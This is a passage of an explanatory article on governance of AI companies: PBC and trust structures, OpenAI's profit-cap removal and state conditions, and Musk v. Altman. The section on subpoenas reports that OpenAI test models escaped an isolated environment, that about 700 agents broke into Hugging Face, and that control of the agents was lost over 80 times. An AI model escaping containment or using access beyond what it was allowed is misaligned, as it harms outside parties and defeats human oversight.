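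Anthropic's PBC status makes it easier for its directors to resist a bidder on safety grounds, but they remain open to legal challenge if safety is a pretext. This does little to help someone trying to end the founders' control, though an investor could use the Craigslist judgment to challenge a new defensive measure aimed at critics.

Chandler also said that eBay had spent much of the trial arguing that its opponents had violated the spirit of their agreements, but had brought no claim for breach of contract or of the implied covenant. He therefore did not rule on either.

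### Promises in a prospectus

Investors might instead argue that they bought because the offering document called the founders stewards of the mission. That phrase is an opinion, and the leading case on opinions is the US Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The justices held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong, but that a company can still be liable if it omits facts about the basis for its opinion and the omission would mislead a reasonable investor.

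Buyers of Anthropic's shares would therefore have to show that the founders didn't believe the description in November 2026, or that the company was hiding something that undermined it, such as a decision to close the safety teams after the offering. A change of mind in 2028 would not be enough, because it wouldn't make the earlier statement false.

In the dispute over Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Auris, the trial court found that the company had committed fraud by describing one milestone to the sellers as "essentially certain" while it knew of a recent patient death and a regulatory investigation that threatened the approval. As the title of Bass, Berry & Sims' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Extracontractual Fraud Claim in Earnout Dispute* indicates, the fraud claim survived the appeal that defeated the sellers' implied-covenant claim. Unlike the implied-covenant claim, it rested on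 a concrete fact that Johnson & Johnson knew and the sellers didn't.

Disclosing a risk, including the risk of mission drift, weakens a later claim of broken expectations, because investors can't easily say they relied on the opposite of what the company told them. Anthropic warns on the cover of its S-1 that its governance structure is "novel" and directs readers to a section on the risks it creates. Outside securities law, the warning also makes a dispute over founder control foreseeable, which leaves less of a gap for the implied covenant to fill.

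The protection does not cover a company that misleads investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court let a case proceed on that theory against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had repeated general warnings about privacy failures without revealing one it had found.

A win wouldn't change who holds Class F. Claims over the registration statement itself expire three years after the offering, in late 2029, even if new facts emerge later.

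### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a written promise

Ben & Jerry's independent directors had an explicit promise in a signed contract, which Anthropic's critics lack. The 2000 merger agreement barred the parent from removing them on its own initiative. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief for the directors and the brand's charitable foundation, quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time assuring people that the board was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The brief also describes, from an opponent's perspective, how Unilever and the new parent, Magnum, answered the claims.

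| Written term | The directors' and foundation's claim | The parents' answer | After the August 2026 ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parent may remove an independent director only if a majority of those directors ask in writing | New eligibility rules removed directors under another name | The directors became ineligible, and nobody removed them | Former directors may challenge the rules |
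| The board has "primary responsibility" for the social mission and brand integrity | Unilever blocked statements on Gaza and Donald Trump | There was no censorship, and the board's role was limited | Dismissed |
| The parent must consult the board's committee in good faith before replacing the chief executive | Unilever decided first and consulted afterward | It tried to consult, and the chief executive resigned | Dismissed |
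| The parent funds the foundation while its work remains "reasonably acceptable" | Unilever and Magnum withheld money after an audit that served as a pretext | Funding became discretionary after ten years, and the audit found deficiencies | Dismissed |

The dispute over the chair, Anuradha Mittal, is the nearest thing in this case to removing a guardian for misconduct. Unilever audited the foundation, where Mittal, a board member since 2008, was a trustee, and then opened an "integrity" investigation. According to the directors' brief, Unilever's general counsel offered Mittal a prominent post at a nonprofit that Unilever would fund if Mittal resigned and the directors dropped their lawsuit. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026) answers the accusations for Mittal's side and presents several of them as objections to how Unilever ran its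 inquiries. In September 2026 Magnum alleged that Mittal had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" and had fostered a toxic culture (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal has sued both companies for defamation in San Francisco, and they are trying to have the suit dismissed. No court has decided whether the accusations are true.

Magnum ended Mittal's term by using the retroactive nine-year limit, which applied whether or not the chair had done anything wrong. Although the parent company had serious accusations and good lawyers, it preferred a new written rule to an argument that the guardian had forfeited its protection.

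Magnum told Reuters that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The directors reply that the agreement contains no term limit and that a company can't use its bylaws to cancel a contractual promise. They also say Magnum assured investors that the brand's governance "will not change as a result of the Demerger". As a fallback, they invoke the implied covenant, arguing that if disqualifying a director isn't "removal", Magnum evaded the promise in bad faith. This use of the covenant is stronger than any available against Anthropic's founders because it protects a written term from evasion.

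On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims, and part of an eighth, in Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the directors' powers were "outlined exhaustively", and he held that they didn't include suing on the company's behalf. The directors had argued that this reading made their rights illusory, since only the parent, or a chief executive the parent appoints, could then enforce the agreement against the parent. The judge acknowledged a tension between the clauses but followed the text. Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* reports that two claims survive in full, both over missed payments under a 2022 settlement. The directors may also contest the eligibility rules, so the implied-covenant theory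 survives, if at all, only as part of that challenge.

Someone could try a similar maneuver on Anthropic's trust. Delaware lets bylaws set qualifications for directors, and the founders have enough votes to pass a bylaw that disqualifies the people the trustees chose. The trust would be better placed to resist than Ben & Jerry's directors were. It owns a share of stock, so it can sue in its own name over its right to elect directors. A bylaw that conflicts with the certificate is also void. In 2010 Delaware's Supreme Court refused to let stockholders use a bylaw to cut short sitting directors' terms, and a bylaw aimed at the trustees' choices would be well suited to a challenge under the Schnell principle. The trustees would need to ask for a court order quickly. Magnum has run Ben & Jerry's without its independent directors while their challenge is pending.

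## OpenAI's profit cap and the conditions set by two attorneys general

OpenAI lost one governance protection without anyone proving that it had departed from its mission. In October 2025 it dropped the cap on its investors' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have sued to stop it, agreed not to object in return for written conditions. Ben & Jerry's directors had only a contract and their own lawyers to defend their powers, whereas two state officials back OpenAI's conditions. Both officials have since investigated the company, and one has sued it.

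### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell equity to investors and staff, while the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole business. Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, but it never published the full set. The nonprofit was entitled to the profit above the caps and also held an ordinary stake, reportedly about 2%. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, a detailed account of the restructuring, cites a 2019 promise by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

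An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit.

The cap made no difference until returns became enormous. If investors had put in $1 billion altogether, all of it under the 100-times cap, they would have received the first $100 billion the company paid out, and the nonprofit would have received everything after that. This example ignores employees' equity and the nonprofit's own 2%. Under the structure in force since October 2025, the nonprofit instead has about 26% of the equity and receives that share of every payout.

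| Total paid out | Investors under the cap | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $100 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $100 billion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion, plus the warrant |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with the new stake if payouts total less than about $135 billion, and worse above that. The break-even point is the investors' combined caps divided by 0.74, the share of the equity that others now own. OpenAI's real investors put in far more than $1 billion, so the real break-even point is much higher, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing the caps.

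The warrant in the last row entitles the nonprofit to extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Starting from the 2025 valuation of roughly $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Obsolete cites a news report that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Even then, the nonprofit in the example would have less than half of what the cap would have given it.

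Obsolete also used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that, and the nonprofit most of the rest. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. These numbers are speculative, but OpenAI designed the cap for this kind of outcome.

### How OpenAI removed it

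OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. The business would have become a PBC, and the nonprofit a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Under pressure from the two attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It also confirmed that ordinary stock would replace the capped interests.

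The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to profits above the caps and received the warrant and the 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, Fortune reported.

The deal required no finding of misconduct because everyone who could have blocked it accepted it. The nonprofit's board approved it, Microsoft consented in exchange for new partnership terms, and investors who could otherwise have reclaimed $26.6 billion agreed because the deal would remove the profit caps.

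The attorneys general had the most leverage before the deal closed, because they could delay it or challenge it in court while investors waited. This let them ask for concessions without proving anything. Their demands went beyond corporate structure. In a September 2025 letter, they told OpenAI that the industry's safety record was inadequate, after reports linking ChatGPT to a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the suicide of a California teenager (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025).

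The legal question in the attorneys general's review was whether the change served the charity's purpose and gave it a fair price. Legal experts told Obsolete that OpenAI should have had to prove that the new structure would advance its mission better than the old one. The attorneys general agreed not to object but never announced such a conclusion. Bonta's agreement records only that he relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

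### Whether the exchange was a good one

OpenAI gave three reasons for the change. Altman argued that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many strong competitors. The company told Bonta that many potential investors had refused to invest because of the nonprofit's role. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the Foundation's stake grows with the business and pays for its philanthropy, giving the Foundation major resources before AGI arrives.

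Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that a profit cap of 100 times the investment seriously limited OpenAI's ability to raise money. Obsolete adds that the caps matter only if the company does extraordinarily well, so investors who wanted them removed must have thought that possible. Mowshowitz argued that control of the company should by itself have entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the equity, before any payment for the lost profits.

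Competition explains why investors prefer ordinary stock, and perhaps why OpenAI had to offer it, but not why a charity should give up most of its claim on the most profitable outcomes, where the public would most need a share. The new stake does have a clear advantage because the Foundation can spend it now, whereas the old right might never have paid anything. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion. But the Foundation has been slow to spend it. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of the stake's September value.

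### Why a charity differs from a PBC

A PBC's board and stockholders can vote to remove its stated benefit. A charity has no stockholders, and the law ties its assets to its purpose. Its directors can't transfer those assets to private investors for less than they are worth, and they normally need a court's approval to use them for a materially different purpose. The state attorney general enforces these limits on the public's behalf.

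Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has authority under a statute on charitable trustees that also covers out-of-state nonprofits with assets or operations in California. Neither attorney general has to own stock to sue.

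This authority covers the Foundation directly but OpenAI Group only indirectly. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit ran the business, so a careless model release could itself be a matter of charity law. Now an attorney general who uses charity law has to show that the Foundation's directors failed in their own duties. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) gives two examples: the directors might appoint, or fail to remove, OpenAI Group directors who undermine the mission, or their safety committee might allow a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

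### The written conditions

Delaware issued a statement of no objection, meaning it would not oppose the deal, subject to conditions. California signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* with the nonprofit (California Department of Justice, 2025). The two sets of terms largely overlap.

The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors but shares the power to remove them. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other stockholders need about 90% of the remaining stock, so Microsoft could stop them by siding with the Foundation. Issuing new shares would make a removal harder to block.

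OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit clause, merge or sell its main assets, create other stock that votes on directors, or amend its certificate in a way that specifically harms the Foundation's rights. Other stockholders therefore can't abandon the mission by themselves, as Anthropic's founders may be able to. But the Foundation has these rights only while it holds its special Class N stock, and its board decides whether to give that stock up. Giving it up is the most direct way for nonprofit control to end and wouldn't require a breach by anyone, although an attorney general could argue that doing so breached the directors' duty to the charity.

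On most matters, OpenAI Group's directors balance profit against the mission, like the directors of any PBC. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. A director who defended a risky release by pointing to customers lost to a rival would be admitting a breach of this rule, although the ordinary balancing duty would allow that defense. The rule is in OpenAI Group's certificate, so the board can't change it alone.

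The memorandum counts everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does as "safety and security issues" but otherwise leaves the term undefined, so it is hard to tell which other decisions count. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying. By September 2026, OpenAI hadn't published its interpretation.

The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair can't sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend the board's meetings and see its papers. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must give the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. Bonta's office is entitled to a copy of the contract, but OpenAI hasn't published it or the September 2024 resolution that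 defines the committee's authority.

Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and OpenAI Group's senior staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. OpenAI Group must also publish a progress report at least once a year, which Delaware's PBC statute doesn't require.

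The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, an amendment that removes or materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, and his office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Bonta would have three weeks to negotiate or go to court, but no veto, so the Foundation could go ahead if he did neither.

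The conditions give the OpenAI Charter limited force. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. Not For Private Gain thinks the Charter's promise to assist a rival would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind OpenAI Group legally, and it isn't there.

### The critics' verdict

Not For Private Gain, whose organizers include a former OpenAI employee, had campaigned for the attorneys general to block the restructuring. In November 2025, based on its comparison of the three structures, it called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but "a substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal.

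| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority stockholder's vote | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety decisions |
| What does the nonprofit own? | About 2%, and all profit above the caps | A stake reportedly worth $30 billion | 26%, and the warrant |
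| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit |

Microsoft's earlier license excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialize it at all. Microsoft's rights now include AGI (last row). The group also worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed, since the extra shares depend on tenfold growth within a fixed period. That could influence the people who are supposed to halt dangerous releases.

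Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Apart from the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023, he had a point at the time. The safety committee's two formal requests for a delay, which became public later, are modest evidence against his claim. But the nonprofit and OpenAI Group boards overlap almost completely, so the same people would be on both sides of most disputes. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and OpenAI Group's own compliance officer helps to provide it.

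### What would follow from a breach

The memorandum sets no penalty and no deadline for correcting a breach. A breach wouldn't automatically restore the profit cap, transfer shares or remove a director. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing, and the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights". An official who thinks OpenAI has broken a condition would therefore have to sue and prove the case.

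| Ground | What the attorney general would have to prove | What a court might order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken condition | OpenAI failed to do something the agreement requires | Compliance with the condition |
| Bad information | OpenAI misstated or left out facts that mattered to the review | Possibly a new challenge to the restructuring, since the promise not to object depended on those facts |
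| Breach of charitable duty | The Foundation's directors were disloyal or careless, or diverted charitable assets | New directors, the return of assets, or limits on future conduct |

A breach is easiest to prove when the condition is specific. For example, the Foundation had until late October 2026 to have a second director who didn't also serve on OpenAI Group's board. When Not For Private Gain reviewed compliance in September, OpenAI hadn't named one, and the two directors it had added in July sat on both boards. Missing that deadline would be a clear breach, but the obvious remedy would be an order to appoint such a director.

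A breach of the safety rule would be much more serious and much harder to show, because the rule concerns directors' motives, which few documents record. An official would first have to establish that a decision about safety reached the directors at all. The group marked OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this condition, meaning that it suspects a breach but has not established one. It reached the same view on the independence of OpenAI Group's directors and on whether the company gives the Foundation enough staff and resources.

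The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group isn't a party in its own name, so a court enforcing the agreement would most naturally order the Foundation to use its powers over the company. The text calls the conditions "Representations" that the attorney general "understands" OpenAI will implement, and then introduces them with the words "It is therefore agreed". OpenAI could argue that some of them only described the planned structure, but that argument would be weak for conditions on future conduct, such as the meetings and annual reports.

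EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California civic groups, bases its campaign on the second ground in the table. In May 2026 it asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, arguing that evidence from the Musk v. Altman trial suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes the evidence, which includes messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that raise doubts about the board's independence. The memorandum doesn't specify what happens if the coalition is right. Bonta would presumably be free to oppose the restructuring, but it closed more than a year ago and investors have since paid for ordinary stock. A judge would be more likely to make OpenAI compensate the Foundation than to restore the caps.

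Charitable duty doesn't depend on the memorandum, so an official could rely on it even if OpenAI had complied with every condition. Taylor's testimony at the same trial would be useful evidence. He described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety", although the agreements give the Foundation the final say over safety. An official could argue that directors who hold this view have given up their main duty as guardians of the mission. The Foundation would reply that its committee has delayed models, and that nobody expects a charity to run the safety tests itself.

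### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

The main test of the conditions so far began in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. About 700 AI agents, programs that act without step-by-step instructions, took part in the attack, which involved more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

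The events before the attack matter more for the conditions. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. This is good evidence of poor judgment, but employees appear to have made these decisions, and the safety rule applies to directors. An attorney general relying on that rule would need to show that the directors knew about the warnings and put commercial interests first, or that the Foundation's directors failed to set up any way to hear about them. No public evidence establishes whether the safety committee knew of the earlier escapes. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation.

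Bonta opened a formal investigation, then served a subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served its own investigative subpoena a year after it let the restructuring proceed. Jennings had warned when the deal closed that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

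On 16 November Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

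The suit's two claims rest on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not on charity law. Bonta probably chose the easier case, since he doesn't have to prove what any director knew or intended, and unfair-competition law provides penalties that the memorandum doesn't. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant, though courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger totals. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the conduct and change its practices, which would matter far more.

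A win on these claims could force OpenAI to test its models more safely, but wouldn't change who controls the company. A win could also cost the charity money, since the Foundation is a defendant and would pay any penalty from assets meant for the public. Bonta could still bring a charity case later, perhaps with evidence from this one. If OpenAI did withhold information from his office, it may also have broken the memorandum's requirement to keep the office informed.

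Bonta's suit eases the worry that elected officials may hesitate to enforce conditions against a major employer and source of tax revenue. He sued even though AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the memorandum doesn't oblige his successors to enforce it.

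### The planned share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026. Days later, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection, not the offering or the Foundation's rights.

The California memorandum doesn't mention a public offering. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval if the offering created new stock with a vote on directors or harmed the Class N rights, and would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice if it involved a change of control or a material cut in those rights. If OpenAI sold ordinary shares and didn't change the Foundation's powers, it could probably go public without giving notice. The offering would still dilute the Foundation's 26% stake, making it easier for other stockholders to reach the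 two-thirds needed to remove directors.

EyesOnOpenAI wants an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the offering, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights will survive it. The timing favors both requests because a company preparing to sell shares has to disclose serious legal threats to buyers, which gives the attorneys general back some of the leverage they had in 2025. Once public investors have bought shares based on the present structure, a court will be even less willing to reopen the exchange that removed the cap.

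## Musk v. Altman: suing over an abandoned founding mission

Elon Musk asked a federal court to stop OpenAI's change of structure, and later to reverse it, which the two attorneys general had decided not to do. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. *Musk v. Altman* is the most serious attempt so far by a private person to undo an AI company's structure because the company had departed from its mission. Musk could afford a long case, knew the defendants well, and obtained the private journal of OpenAI's president. He lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

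### From a "founding agreement" to a charitable trust

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a "Founding Agreement" to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and share its technology openly. No one had signed such a document. Musk pieced the agreement together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. He withdrew the suit that June and sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024, eventually bringing 26 claims.

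The federal suit relied partly on an implied-in-fact contract, which, unlike the implied covenant of good faith, is a whole agreement that a court infers from people's conduct. The evidence for one was thin. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed the emails Musk relied on. He had replied "Agree on all" when Altman proposed a nonprofit working "for the good of the world", and "Sounds good" when Brockman described the organization's altruistic aims. The judge found no contract or gift document that set terms. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain, but it promised to open source the technology only "when applicable".

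The contract theory never reached trial. The judge made Musk narrow his claims, and in October 2025 Musk dropped that theory in favor of unjust enrichment, the claim that OpenAI had received a benefit at his expense and could not fairly keep it. Several other claims failed because Musk was the wrong person to bring them.

| Claim | What happened | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-dealing by the charity's directors | Dismissed in March 2025 | Musk was no longer a director or member, and the attorney general hadn't authorized him to sue |
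| Breach of fiduciary duty, on the nonprofit's behalf | Dismissed in May 2025 | A donor can't sue in the charity's place |
| Implied-in-fact contract | Dropped in October 2025 | Musk chose unjust enrichment instead |
| Microsoft interfered with that contract | Ended in January 2026 | It depended on the contract claim |
| Microsoft unjustly enriched itself | Ended in January 2026 | Musk had given Microsoft nothing directly |
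| Fraud | Survived until shortly before trial | The jury received only the trust and enrichment claims against OpenAI |
| Antitrust and false advertising | Put off to a second phase | The judge wanted to try the trust claim quickly |

Musk's remaining claims were against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and against Microsoft for knowingly aiding the breach of trust.

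### What turns a gift into a trust

If someone gives a hospital a million dollars for its general purposes, the hospital can spend the money on research or on a parking garage. If the donor gives the money to support medical research, the hospital holds it in trust for research, and a court can stop it from spending the money on the garage. The donor doesn't have to use the word "trust", but must show an intention to commit particular property to a charitable purpose. If the hospital breaks the trust, the donor doesn't normally get the money back unless the gift included an express condition. California courts prefer to read an unclear gift as a trust rather than a conditional gift.

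Musk said he gave OpenAI money on the condition that it would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said he had made an ordinary gift to an organization whose mission he liked. In the same court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial. She also rejected the idea that a gift can create a trust only if the donor's purpose differs from the charity's own mission. A gift for medical research can create a trust even when the recipient is a research hospital.

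That reading helps donors who want to hold an AI laboratory to its original mission, but it leaves open which assets such a trust would cover. Musk's $38 million had paid for salaries and rent, and the defendants argued that OpenAI spent it years before he sued. A judge who found that the money was held in trust would still have had to explain why the trust extended to a company that investors had since valued at $852 billion.

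### Why a donor's right to sue is disputed

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in a case brought by a charity's own trustees, the state's supreme court let people with a "special interest" in a trust sue too. The court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, but it also recognized that attorneys general can't police every charity.

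It was less clear whether donors could sue. The *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law by American legal scholars, expressly excluded them in its 1959 edition and included them in 2012. Between those editions, a California appeal court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery that the university had failed to fill with a qualified person. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the 2012 rule. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and held that Musk could sue both as the trust's creator and because he had a special interest in it.

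Much of the money Musk donated went through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that legally owns the money while the donor recommends where to send it. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up his legal interest along with his ownership. The judge answered that the funds had followed his advice, and that OpenAI's rule would leave many charitable trusts with no one to enforce them.

Before trial, the judge decided the question of donor standing in Musk's favor. The verdict left it unanswered, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* describes it as open. The judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court could reject it. Even under her ruling, a donor may have fewer remedies than a public official. California's statute on removing a charity's directors lists only directors, a minimum number of members and the attorney general as able to request removal.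 Musk had asked Attorney General Bonta to join him or authorize his suit, and The Next Web reports that Bonta declined to join.

### The injunction refused in March 2025

In November 2024 Musk, xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion until trial. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 4 March 2025.

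The judge called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up". She found the emails "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. If a trust existed, she thought everything else favored Musk. Using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause "significant and irreparable harm", and an order blocking it would only hold Altman and Brockman to their own promises. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), took her to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in the conversion plan.

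The other requests were much weaker. xAI's claim that OpenAI had told investors not to fund rivals rested on news articles, and xAI had raised more than $11 billion. Two people with Microsoft ties had left their roles with OpenAI's board before Musk complained about them. In February 2025, a group Musk led offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, and the judge wrote that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

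### The evidence at trial

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and included 11 days of testimony. Gonzalez Rogers had split it into liability and remedies phases. The nine jurors were only advisory, so the final decision was hers.

Musk's best evidence came from 2017. That September he told his co-founders to start their own company or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In November, after giving Musk similar assurances, Brockman wrote in his journal that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The journal is strong evidence that Brockman knew the assurances might prove false, but it doesn't prove that a plan was settled, since OpenAI didn't create its for-profit company until 2019.

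Musk's lawyers also showed that the nonprofit later transferred its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit company. Brockman's stake in that company was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, compared the transfer to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. Musk also had a 2018 email to use against Microsoft, in which its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI's donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

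OpenAI's witnesses testified that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company, as long as he controlled it. He had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and left after the others refused. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he objected only after ChatGPT succeeded and he had a rival to promote. They pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, making it one of the richest charities in the world. Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, did not support his account of the founding promises, according to The Next Web.

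Altman's honesty took up hours of testimony. Five witnesses described him as dishonest, and he admitted to having "told the occasional lie". Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Molo, said in closing that the defendants couldn't win unless jurors believed Altman. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that no document or other witness supported Musk's testimony.

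The jury heard little about whether OpenAI had become less safe. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety and told them the trial was about an alleged breach of charitable trust. Musk could therefore have won by proving that OpenAI had broken a promise about its nonprofit form, even if its safety work had been excellent. The claim would have been little help to a plaintiff whose real complaint was a reckless release.

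### What Musk wanted the court to do

In January 2026 Musk wanted money for himself. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026), a legal blog's account of Musk's filing, gives the results:

| Defendant | Low estimate | High estimate |
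| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
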